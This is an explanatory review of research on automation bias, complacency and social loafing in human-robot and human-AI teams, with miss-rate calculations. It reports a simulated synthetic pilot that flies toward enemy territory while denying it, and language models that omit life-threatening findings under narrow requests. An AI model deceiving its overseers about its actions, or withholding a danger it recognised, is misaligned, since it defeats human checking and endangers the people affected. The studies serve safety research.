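The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.029, meaning chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time. This seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same statistic (Z = −1.83) would give a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had predicted the direction and preregistered the study, so a one-sided test is defensible. But each person had only five chances to show a difference, all in a single session.

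The evidence that the two groups put in equal effort is not conclusive either. The sample was large enough to detect only a large difference between them, so a small drop in effort could have gone unnoticed. The statistical tests of area and search time also left out the fourth block, the one with the unmarked defects.

Differences in practice could also explain the result, without any loafing or complacency. People working alone had been finding defects by themselves from the start, while people working after the robot had gone through 240 images without meeting an unmarked defect. By the fourth block, those working after the robot had had less practice at finding defects by themselves and were looking for something they had not yet seen in the task. The same would be true if the red marks had come from a computer program that nobody called a partner.

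The setting was also quite different from real teamwork. A partition separated participants from the robot, and they never communicated with it or worked on a board together. Cymek and colleagues did not measure whether participants felt part of a team. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers said they expected a larger loss of motivation in long shifts of routine work with little feedback, but would need to test this with skilled workers in real workplaces. Students who know they are being studied may try harder than usual.

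Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show whether it matters that the robot is a teammate rather than a tool, because the experiment compared people who had a robot partner with people who had no partner. Testing this would have required a third group who received the same red marks from something described as inspection software.

### Sharing a task without checking it

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing teamwork without reliance. In *Social Loafing with Robots*, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) asked people to put a set number of cotton balls, in set colours, into gift bags. Sometimes participants had their own collection box while their partner worked separately. At other times the two shared a box, and the experimenters told participants they were working towards a common result. The partner was a human for some participants and a robot for others.

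Participants filled about as many bags and made about as many mistakes whether or not they shared a box, and whether their partner was a human or a robot. But they reported the least effort when they shared a box with the robot. Onnasch and Panayotidis had expected more loafing with a robot than with a human, because people might feel less need to justify themselves to a machine. They suggested that their performance measures may have been too insensitive, or that the team may not have felt real enough to participants.

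The tasks differ in a way that may matter more than either of these explanations. Participants filling gift bags shared a result with the robot, but its work could not replace theirs. If they slowed down, there would be fewer bags in the box, however good the robot was. In the circuit-board task, the robot had already done nearly all of what the participant was there to do, and only this experiment found a loss of performance. This fits the view that people respond mainly to reliable help, although it's hard to be confident from two small laboratory studies with such different tasks.

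*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, a conceptual paper by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, defines algorithmic loafing as mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. This behaviour is hard to distinguish from automation bias. Calling it loafing suggests a motive, but a person who accepts wrong advice may be unmotivated, overconfident in the machine or short of time, and their behaviour looks the same in each case.

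### Changing the label or the manner

A cleaner way to test whether it matters what people think they are working with is to keep the help identical and change only its description. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with 265 physicians (138 radiologists and 127 in internal or emergency medicine). Each physician diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Some read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Human experts had produced all of the advice and had deliberately made it wrong for two of the eight patients.

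The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but they still followed it. Physicians in both specialties were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected all of the wrong advice. Among the other physicians, the figures were about 42% and 17%.

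The label changed how radiologists rated the advice but had no detectable effect on how they used it, which is another reason not to measure reliance by questionnaire. Because every group received advice, we can't tell how many of the errors physicians would have made without it. Gaube and colleagues also compared an AI with a human expert rather than a teammate with a tool, and they recorded diagnoses and ratings but not how carefully physicians examined the X-rays.

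How a machine talks to people seems to have more effect than whether it is called a teammate or a tool. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults which of two countries had the larger population. After each answer, an AI recommended the other country, so its advice was wrong whenever the person had been right. Some participants got a message that only noted their choice and gave the recommendation. Others got a warmer, somewhat longer message that first acknowledged their point of view and called their answer understandable.

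People who received the warmer message were more likely to change their answer. Their odds of abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one were 1.51 times as high as with the neutral message, and their odds of correcting a wrong answer were 1.80 times as high. For example, if 40% of people would give up a correct answer after the neutral message, odds 1.51 times as high would raise this to about 50%.

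The warmer message contained no more information about the populations, so participants had no better reason to believe it. The difference between the two odds ratios was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that warmth made people better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. It seems to have made them more willing to follow advice in general. The message combined praise, personal wording, warmth and extra length, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also doesn't show that people checked less, because the only measure of checking was a questionnaire about how often they verify information.

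### A human disguised as an AI

A team may perform worse if its members believe that one of their teammates is an AI, though not necessarily because anyone relies on it too much. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. Ten teams consisted entirely of people new to the task. In another 12 teams, "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI agent, controlled the speed. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

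The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings, even though she was an expert. The gap was significant for the two smaller ring sizes but not for the largest. Participants' trust in Alice rose over the three sessions, but the gap was significant only in the second and third, so low trust is unlikely to explain it.

People teamed with Alice made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although Alice made about as many as a human in the same role. This does not look like loafing. They also spoke less often and more briefly. Qin and colleagues think these people were trying to compensate for what they saw as shortcomings in the AI, and that this upset the team's coordination. If so, believing that a teammate was an AI led people to intervene too much, which is closer to disuse than to overreliance.

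Although a human controlled Alice throughout, the AI label was not the only difference between her and the human teammates. She had an altered voice, used a monitor and keyboard instead of a headset and hand controller, and had far more experience than her novice teammates. The two kinds of team also took part in separate phases of the study. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, and two beginners may find it harder to coordinate with an expert than with a third beginner.

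### Who has to act

Apart from what people call a machine, teams differ in how they divide up the decisions. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), studied this with 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes, and the participant had to make sure that each target was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one at each of these levels of autonomy:

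- **Manual:** the drones found targets, and the participant labelled them.
- **Advice:** the drones suggested a label, and the participant selected one.
- **Consent:** the drones filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drones labelled and confirmed the target by themselves, and the participant could review and change the label afterwards.

At every level at which the drones suggested or chose labels, they mislabelled two targets and missed another two in each mission. The researchers had told participants that the drones would be about 90% reliable.

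| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Participants choosing a wrong route | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

Participants correctly identified significantly more targets under consent and veto than under the other two arrangements, and they found the work less demanding. Consent and veto produced similar results on both measures, but under veto participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected than under consent or advice, and they found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people became complacent when the drones no longer needed their approval.

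Much of this does not show in the overall score, because the drones were usually right and a participant who corrected very little could still score high. There were too few wrong routes to draw any firm conclusion about the missions themselves. The researchers also reported no statistical test for the uncorrected labels, and they excluded six people whose trust scores or number of manual photographs were far from the average. Those six may have been the people who relied on the drones most or least.

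Participants worked with "agent teammates" in all four missions, so despite its title, the study did not compare teammates with tools. When asked how well the team coordinated, between 10% and 20% of participants skipped the question, and the rest gave nearly the same rating each time. Rebensky and colleagues suspected that the drones may still have felt more like tools. Trust did not differ significantly between the levels either. Consent and veto differed in whether a person had to act before the label became final, and that was apparently enough to change how many errors participants caught.

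### Separating teaming from reliability

Loafing and complacency can produce the same missed defect, but they should develop differently. Someone who loafs because they believe a partner shares the job should ease off as soon as they learn about the partner. Someone who becomes complacent needs time to find out that the partner is reliable. In the experiments with two human monitors, believing that someone else was watching was enough to make people ease off, but the second inspectors of chemical products checked less as they gained experience of their partner's work. In the circuit-board experiment, the researchers could not tell loafing from complacency because the robot made no mistakes until the last block. If it had also missed a few defects in the first block, they could have seen whether people were less attentive from the start.

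Complacency may not be the full explanation. In the original flight-simulator experiments, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every fault, even when the software's reliability was constant. The circuit-board inspectors had no competing task either, yet those with a robot partner still seem to have missed more defects. This could be because the robot was a partner, because searching circuit boards for an hour and a half is more tiring than watching four gauges, or because unmarked defects had become so rare.

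Reliable help of any kind, along with arrangements that let work go through without a person's approval, can therefore explain most of the reduced checking in these human–machine experiments. There is some evidence that a humanlike manner makes people more willing to follow advice, but much less evidence that the word "teammate" has an effect by itself. None of these experiments compared how thoroughly two groups checked the same machine when it was called a teammate for one group and a tool for the other. Labels may also have little lasting effect in practice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human–AI teams, found that people's view of an AI shifts with experience and with how much responsibility it takes on.

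The best evidence that teaming has a separate effect comes from people who monitor a machine with another person. An organisation that adds a second human reviewer to check a reliable but imperfect AI may therefore gain less than it expects, because each reviewer can rely on the other as well as on the AI.

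## Which risks do people miss when a machine is helping them look?

People who check a machine less usually catch more of the risks it flags than they would alone. The extra risks they miss are mainly those it fails to flag or gets wrong.

Suppose a radiologist reads chest X-rays with software that marks lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The software may overlook a nodule, or mark one and wrongly label it harmless. The patient may also have a collapsed lung, which the software does not look for. In each case the evidence is in the image, and the radiologist might well have found it without help. But people miss these three risks for somewhat different reasons, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments.

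### Events the aid did not announce

To measure the harm an aid does, researchers need a group of people who do the same task without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each on a personal computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for pointers that strayed into a red zone. The map and gauges produced 100 events that needed a response.

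Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong directives for another six.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
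|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Six events that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Six events on which it gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka gives no separate score for the unaided students on the six wrong-directive events. The table shows what remains of their total after subtracting the other two rows.)

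Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. This is the conditional miss rate, measured against a proper baseline. The rows of the table are harder to compare with each other, because any response to the six unannounced events counted, even a wrong one. That may be partly why the unaided students did so much better on those six than on the 88.

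Excessive faith in the aid does not seem to explain the misses. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed that it announced only about 81%. They also did no better with the joystick than the students without the aid, so they had not simply moved their attention from the gauges to the target. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the events made more errors. However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, and some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

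### Following a wrong directive

On average, the students followed 3.9 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The instrument that contradicted the directives was on the same screen, and the students knew it was always right.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. During one simulated flight, the computer falsely warned of an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators that would accompany a real fire.

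The pilots' decision had some justification. Ignoring a real fire could be far worse than shutting down a healthy engine on an aircraft that can fly without it, so a pilot with no time to check should probably obey the warning. But checking the other indicators takes very little time, and losing an engine needlessly makes the rest of the flight more dangerous.

When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. They may have filled in the cues from what they knew about engine fires, or they may have believed at the time that they saw them. Interviews after the flight cannot establish which. A pilot who never checked may therefore sincerely report having checked, so an investigator needs recordings as well as the crew's account to find out whether the crew verified a warning.

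Telling the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this only in a later analysis of the same data. Feeling accountable could make people careful, or careful people could be more likely to feel accountable. A second crew member did not reduce either kind of error when Skitka tested pairs of students.

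### Dangers the cue does not point to

An aid can do its own job perfectly and still lead people to miss something else. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied this with a simulated helmet display that superimposed symbols on the wearer's view. Eight soldiers and eight civilians searched hilly terrain, projected on the walls of a room, for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. The display had an arrow, which was always accurate, that pointed towards every tank and half of the mines but never towards a soldier. The arrow turned into a marker once the object came into view.

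On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which the arrow never pointed to. The device was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, and it contrasted more with the background than the other targets did. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

Participants reported the device on 72% of the trials in which it appeared near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it appeared near a cued tank. They found nearly all the ordinary targets. The arrow's benefit is easiest to see with the land mines, which appeared both with and without it. The arrow made people much faster at finding mines, but not significantly more accurate.

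The drop from 72% to 53% may not be entirely due to the arrow. All the tanks had arrows and none of the soldiers did, so people may have missed the device partly because a tank is more distracting than a soldier. Participants could also report only one object per trial. The display went dark once they reported the tank, so people who found it quickly had less time to notice the device. This is realistic in that people often stop searching when they have found something, but it means we can't tell from the experiment whether they missed the device because they looked in too small an area or because they stopped too soon.

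A simple model of search shows why both should happen. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a standard version in which a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on reaching the target. Let N be the number of other objects, t the time needed to inspect one, and a the time needed to respond. An unaided person looks through half of the other objects on average, so the search takes

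a + tN/2

With a perfect cue, people inspect only the target, so the search takes a + t, where a is the time to inspect one object and t is the time to respond. If there are 48 other objects, each inspection takes a quarter of a second and responding takes one second, the cue cuts the average search from 7 seconds to 1.25.

The cue saves this time by letting the person skip the other objects. If one of those objects is a danger that nobody has asked about, a person searching unaided has an even chance of inspecting it before they reach the target. With a perfect cue, they never inspect it unless they happen to notice it. The nuclear device in Yeh's study was conspicuous and close to the other target, which may be why people still found it on about half of the cued trials. They would presumably have found a less obvious or more distant danger less often.

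Later work supports the benefit of cues more firmly than the finding that they make people miss uncued targets. Warden ran three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality, each with an important uncued target. Cues improved search in all three, and people tended to follow the cue when it pointed to the wrong object. They also missed the important uncued target more often when a cue was present, but this was only a trend. Yeh (2000) found in an earlier dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that the size of the effect depended on how reliable the cue was. That could help explain why the results differ, because the cues in the 1998 experiment were never wrong and Warden's sometimes were.

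### Wrong suggestions in breast imaging

Professionals reading medical images also follow wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated the images correctly about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the very experienced about 46%.

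Because every image came with a suggestion, the study cannot show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. The right suggestions probably raised their scores, so the gap between 80% and 20% overstates the harm done by the wrong ones. In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the other physicians did, which also suggests that expertise helps.

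But experience does not protect people from every kind of error. In another study, Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. An expert may be well placed to spot a wrong suggestion, but has nothing to examine when no warning comes. In a review of automation bias with modern AI, Conti and Romeo (2025) treat professional expertise as one of several interacting influences, along with people's knowledge of AI and how hard the advice is to verify.

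### AI models that leave out what nobody asked for

People overlook things outside their task even when no machine is helping them. In one experiment, radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules, and 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted into a scan, though some had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, a paper based on tests run in June 2026, asked whether AI models do something similar. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases from templates. Each described a lung nodule together with a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. Four language models received each case with three different instructions:

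- an open instruction to report all clinically significant findings
- a focused instruction to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule
- a strict instruction to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding in almost every case. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strict instruction, none reported it.

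Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap. For each case, a model scores 1 if it reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't, and the gap is the score under the open instruction minus the score under the narrow one. Shin counts only cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction. This excludes findings the model could not recognise, so any remaining gap is an effect of the instruction.

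A fair criticism of the strict condition is that the models were doing as they were told, since mentioning the collapsed lung would have broken the instruction. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiments also missed the gorilla because of an instruction, and that a faithful answer to a badly framed question can still hide a danger. The focused condition is better evidence, because a request for a detailed work-up of a nodule does not forbid mentioning an emergency, and a human colleague would surely mention one. Even so, the comparison with human blindness is loose, because the radiologists had not noticed the gorilla, whereas the models had all the information and reported the emergency when the question was broader.

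The effect varied widely between models. In a smaller test with 24 cases, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. GPT-5 returned many empty answers, which left only nine usable pairs for the focused instruction. Answer length also seemed to matter. Answers to a single narrow question averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost none of the short answers mentioned the danger.

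A second model could catch findings that the first leaves out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of GPT-4o mini's narrow reports along with the original case, and told it to flag any critical finding that the report had left out. It caught the missing finding in all 24 cases, and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no such finding.

These results come from written cases that explicitly stated the dangerous finding, and two language models judged the answers. Shin's experiments with images used a pasted star or disc instead of real disease, and a later check found that two of the 12 original images were not X-rays. The rates are evidence that a narrow request can suppress a warning, but they are not estimates of how often this happens in hospitals.

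### Do the two kinds of inattention add up?

Shin also argues that the model's omission and the human's complacency can compound, because a danger has to pass "two attention gates in series" to be noticed. Shin infers this from earlier research on automation, as the experiments had no human participants.

Whether a model's report helps depends on how it affects the person's own search. In an invented example, a radiologist working alone misses 20% of collapsed lungs, and the model leaves 92% of them out of its report. If the radiologist examines each scan as thoroughly as before, they still miss 20% of the cases the model omits, and the two together miss about 18% of all collapsed lungs, slightly fewer than the radiologist would miss alone. But if a tidy report on a nodule makes the radiologist less thorough, and they now miss half of the omitted cases, the two together miss 46%, more than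 twice as many as the radiologist would miss without the report.

The cueing experiments make the second outcome plausible, since people found fewer nuclear devices when an accurate arrow pointed at something else. But an arrow in a landscape is very different from a written report. To test the inference directly, researchers would have to give radiologists the same scans with no report, a narrow report and a complete one, then count the dangerous findings they miss each time.

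Such a test would also need to control who chooses the question. A doctor who asks an AI only about a nodule is already thinking about the nodule, and might overlook a collapsed lung whether or not the AI answers. The doctor and the model would then both miss the collapsed lung because the same question had narrowed their searches, even if the doctor did not rely on the model at all.

### When the gain is worth the loss

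Cues are most useful for things that are hard to see. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* reports experiments in which people searched crowded displays for a target, sometimes with a yellow box around every item. The boxes reduced errors for the faintest targets but not for clearer ones. Because they marked every possible location, they could show people where to look without steering them away from any item. A cue that marks only one object saves more time but can steer people away from the others.

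For an aid that flags some risks and not others, the 1999 flight experiment gives a rough idea of the trade. Students with the aid responded correctly to 13 percentage points more of the events it announced, and noticed 38 points fewer of those it didn't. Leaving wrong directives aside, and supposing that these two effects stay the same, let f be the share of events that the aid announces. It then improves the overall score when

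13 × f > 38 × (1 − f)

which means that it has to announce about three-quarters of all events. If an unannounced event does ten times as much harm as an announced one, it has to announce about 97%.

Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitor an automated aid less well as it becomes more reliable. This suggests that as an aid's average score improves, it will miss fewer events, but its users may become less likely to catch the rare ones it does miss.

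## How does a missed risk become a failed mission?

A risk gets past a team of one person and one machine only if both miss it. Let m be the share of risks that the machine misses, and c the conditional miss rate, the share of those that the person misses too. The team's miss rate is then

m × c

In the circuit-board experiment, the robot failed to mark 5 of the 96 defects, so its miss rate, m, was 5.2%. Cymek and colleagues found that people working alone missed about 15% of those five defects, while people working after the robot missed 34%. If people had searched as well after the robot as they did alone, the person and robot together would have missed about 0.8% of all defects (5.2% × 15%). At the 34% rate, the pair missed about 1.8%, more than twice as many. But a person working alone missed about 20% of all defects, more than ten times as many as the pair.

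This calculation assumes that people left all the robot's correct marks in place. It also assumes that the five defects are typical of what an inspection robot would miss, but the researchers chose them. Real machine vision can miss very fine cracks that people often recognise, which would make c lower, though c would be higher if the machine missed defects that are also hard for people to spot.

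The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed 5 of 24 in the last. The pair missed about 7% of defects in that quarter, compared with an average of 1.8% over the whole session. A mission that fell in the last quarter would have faced the higher miss rate.

People can also miss the same things as a machine without relying on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences without help, and had an AI fact-checker rate the same sentences. The human raters' majority verdict was right for 80.6% of all the sentences, but for only 71.3% of the 280 that the AI was least confident about. The raters had not seen the AI's answers, so some sentences must have been hard for both.

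An organisation that multiplies the machine's miss rate by a person's usual miss rate may underestimate how often both miss the same risk, even if nobody is complacent.

### When the machine misses the worst risks

A miss rate gives every missed risk the same weight. By that measure, a person and a machine together can't do worse than the person alone if the machine misses fewer risks than the person would and the person accepts everything it catches. Even if the people who worked after the robot hadn't looked at all, the pair would have missed only 5.2% of defects.

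The result can be different if the robot's few misses are the most serious risks. Suppose a batch of boards has 100 defects, of which 95 are trivial and cost $1 each if they get through. The other five could start a fire and cost $100 each. The robot marks every trivial defect and none of the dangerous ones. As in the experiment, people miss 15% of defects when they inspect alone and 34% of the unmarked defects when they inspect after the robot.

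| | Trivial defects missed | Dangerous defects missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.25 | 0.75 | $89 |
| Person after the robot | 0 | 1.7 | $170 |

The person and robot together miss fewer than two defects on average, compared with 15 for the person alone, but they lose nearly twice as much money. With the robot, the person misses 14.25 fewer trivial defects but 0.95 more dangerous ones, so the pair loses more money than the person alone whenever a dangerous defect costs more than 15 times as much as a trivial one.

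More generally, let h be the share of risks that a person working alone misses, and suppose that a risk the machine misses does g times as much harm as one it catches. The pair does worse than the person alone when

g × m × (c − h) > (1 − m) × h

The left side is the extra harm from risks the person would have caught without the machine. The right side is the harm the machine prevents by catching what the person would have missed. A lower m helps on both sides, but the benefit can disappear if the remaining misses are more serious, or if people check less because the machine is better.

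Whether a real machine misses the worst risks depends on what its designers and users asked it to look for. Shin's language models, for example, often left out an emergency when asked about a lung nodule.

### After the work is approved

A missed defect becomes dangerous only when an inspector approves the board and others act on that approval. The approval looks the same whether the inspector searched carefully or moved the mouse without paying attention, so the next person can't tell how reliable it is.

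Suppose the robot and the first inspector together let 1.8% of defects through, and a supervisor then inspects the boards. If the supervisor catches 85% of the remaining defects, about 0.3% of the original defects get through. If the supervisor takes the earlier approval as proof that the boards are sound and catches only half, 0.9% get through. Each further check will miss some share of the defects that reach it, and the people doing it may be relying on all the earlier approvals.

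People are most likely to loaf when their partner's earlier checks have been good, as they were for the second checkers of chemical products. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier studies found no loafing after a moderately reliable partner, and that people could even work harder after a poor one.

Other team members may also stop looking when they share the job at the same time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 48 pairs and 48 individuals. The students used the flight simulation from the 1999 study, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives.

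In each pair, the pilot followed the target with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other work. The experimenters told both people that they were responsible for monitoring.

The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. Overall, the crews missed an average of 1.85 events out of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large.

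There are several possible reasons why the second person didn't help. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and when they noticed an event they could only tell the pilot, not respond themselves. They may also have left the monitoring to the pilot or the aid. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a co-pilot with no other task might have been more useful. In a companion study at NASA, professional pilots in two-person crews made similar errors, but no pilots worked alone for comparison.

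### Running out of time

A person may notice a machine's mistake too late. Suppose the aircraft with the faulty compass is flying at 240 kilometres per hour. An error of five degrees takes it about 350 metres off course every minute, so after half an hour it reaches closed airspace 10.5 kilometres to the side of its route. A pilot who checks the aircraft's position against the map every ten minutes has at least 20 minutes left to turn, while one who checks every 40 minutes may discover the error only after the aircraft has entered the closed airspace.

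A pilot can notice a failure at once and still be slow to recover from it, because someone who is out of the loop takes longer to work out what has gone wrong. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people do a navigation task with a computer adviser that later failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. They thought the main reason was that people had gone from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

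Machines can also use up recovery time by giving recommendations that are hard to understand. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give an invented example of an airport AI that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the controller struggles to understand the recommendation, they spend time on it that could have gone into planning. They may then accept it without understanding it, or learn from repeated trouble to ignore the AI. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn recommend that designers trace each possible failure through the decisions that follow, because later steps can amplify or dampen an error. Their paper proposes a method and doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

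### Missions with a synthetic pilot

Researchers at Arizona State University have studied whole missions in a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. A navigator supplies the route, a pilot controls the aircraft, and a photographer takes pictures of targets. They communicate by text, and each depends on information from the others. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three experiments in which the pilot was a computer agent or a person posing as one. Each team started a 40-minute mission with 1,000 points and lost points for missed targets, a low rate of good photographs and time spent in warning or alarm states.

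*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared teams whose pilot was a computer, a novice human or an experienced human. *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) reports that the teams with the experienced pilot performed best, and that the other two kinds of team did not differ significantly from each other.

In a later experiment, McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, had 22 teams fly ten missions in which the equipment or the pilot sometimes failed. Each team had two participants and a trained experimenter who posed as a synthetic pilot with a limited vocabulary. There were three kinds of failure:

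- **Display failures** affected the flight information that the pilot and photographer shared. The team had 400 seconds to exchange the information by text and take a good photograph.
- **Agent failures** made the pilot misunderstand a message or fail to anticipate what the team needed. To recover, the participants had to keep sending it the correct information about the target.
- **A simulated cyberattack** near the end of the last mission made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying that it was doing so. One of the participants had to notice the course and report it.

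The cyberattack shows why asking the machine is not an independent check. If a navigator had asked the automated pilot where it was going, it would have given a false answer. The navigator could have discovered the problem only by comparing the aircraft's course with the plan.

The teams with the lowest scores trusted the synthetic pilot less than the others, and trust fell over time in teams at every performance level. Bad missions may have lowered the trust ratings, because participants gave them after the fourth and tenth missions, when they already knew how those missions had gone. The ratings therefore don't show that low trust caused poor performance.

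How the teams communicated may be a better clue to how they recovered. The teams were better at overcoming failures when their coordination was neither rigid nor erratic. Lematta counted messages whose content, or pairing of sender and recipient, was new to the team. The best teams sent more of these than the middle group, and teams generally sent more of them in missions with new kinds of failure. Varied communication may have helped teams recover, or more capable teams may have communicated in more varied ways for other reasons.

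These missions therefore provide evidence about recovery but not directly about overreliance. The experimenters didn't make some teams rely on the pilot more than others, so we can't tell how many points teams lost because of overreliance.

Another simulator study, *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, varied how much a mission depended on human intervention. Participants flew a maritime surveillance mission with an automated pilot. In one version, the automated pilot followed a set route, and the participant had to intervene to keep it from flying over enemy ships that would damage the aircraft. In the other, it avoided the ships by itself. The aircraft suffered less damage in the second version and the team's performance was more predictable, but missions took longer. Letting the machine handle a risk it can reliably detect may protect the mission better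 than relying on a person to catch it.

### Where the spare attention goes

One argument for automating part of a mission is that people can put the effort they save into the rest of it. Stevenson (2025) examined this in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, a study of 240 people in teams of six. Each team drove a convoy of three simulated vehicles, each with a driver and a lookout. All six members searched for assigned targets, such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian, and the lookouts also had to watch a tablet for shapes that matched a description.

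Every team completed four 16-minute drives. In one, they had no help. In another, the vehicles drove themselves, but the drivers had to be ready to take back control. In a third, a detection system alerted the lookout in the lead vehicle when its cameras picked up the target. The fourth combined automated driving with the detection system.

After each drive, participants rated several kinds of workload from 0 to 100. With automated driving, the drivers' average ratings fell from 52 to 46 for mental demand, from 58 to 39 for monitoring their own performance, and from 60 to 45 for coordinating with the team. The lookouts' overall workload barely changed across the drives. The detection system alerted only one of the three lookouts, who still had to confirm targets on an extra screen. All three still had to watch for shapes.

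The drivers evidently had less to do, but the paper reports only these ratings, not how many targets the teams found. The drivers may have used their spare attention to search, or they may have relaxed. The lower rating for coordination is weak evidence that they didn't take on much more of the shared search. Lower workload is a benefit in itself if people would otherwise be overloaded, but it improves the mission's outcome only if they use the freed attention well or make fewer mistakes because they are less tired.

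### Lost skill and lost attention

A person may take over badly because they were inattentive or because they can no longer do the task well. An inattentive person needs to start looking again, and may do so as soon as they know the machine is off. Looking harder won't fully make up for a lost skill, which takes practice to regain.

The best-known recent evidence for lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

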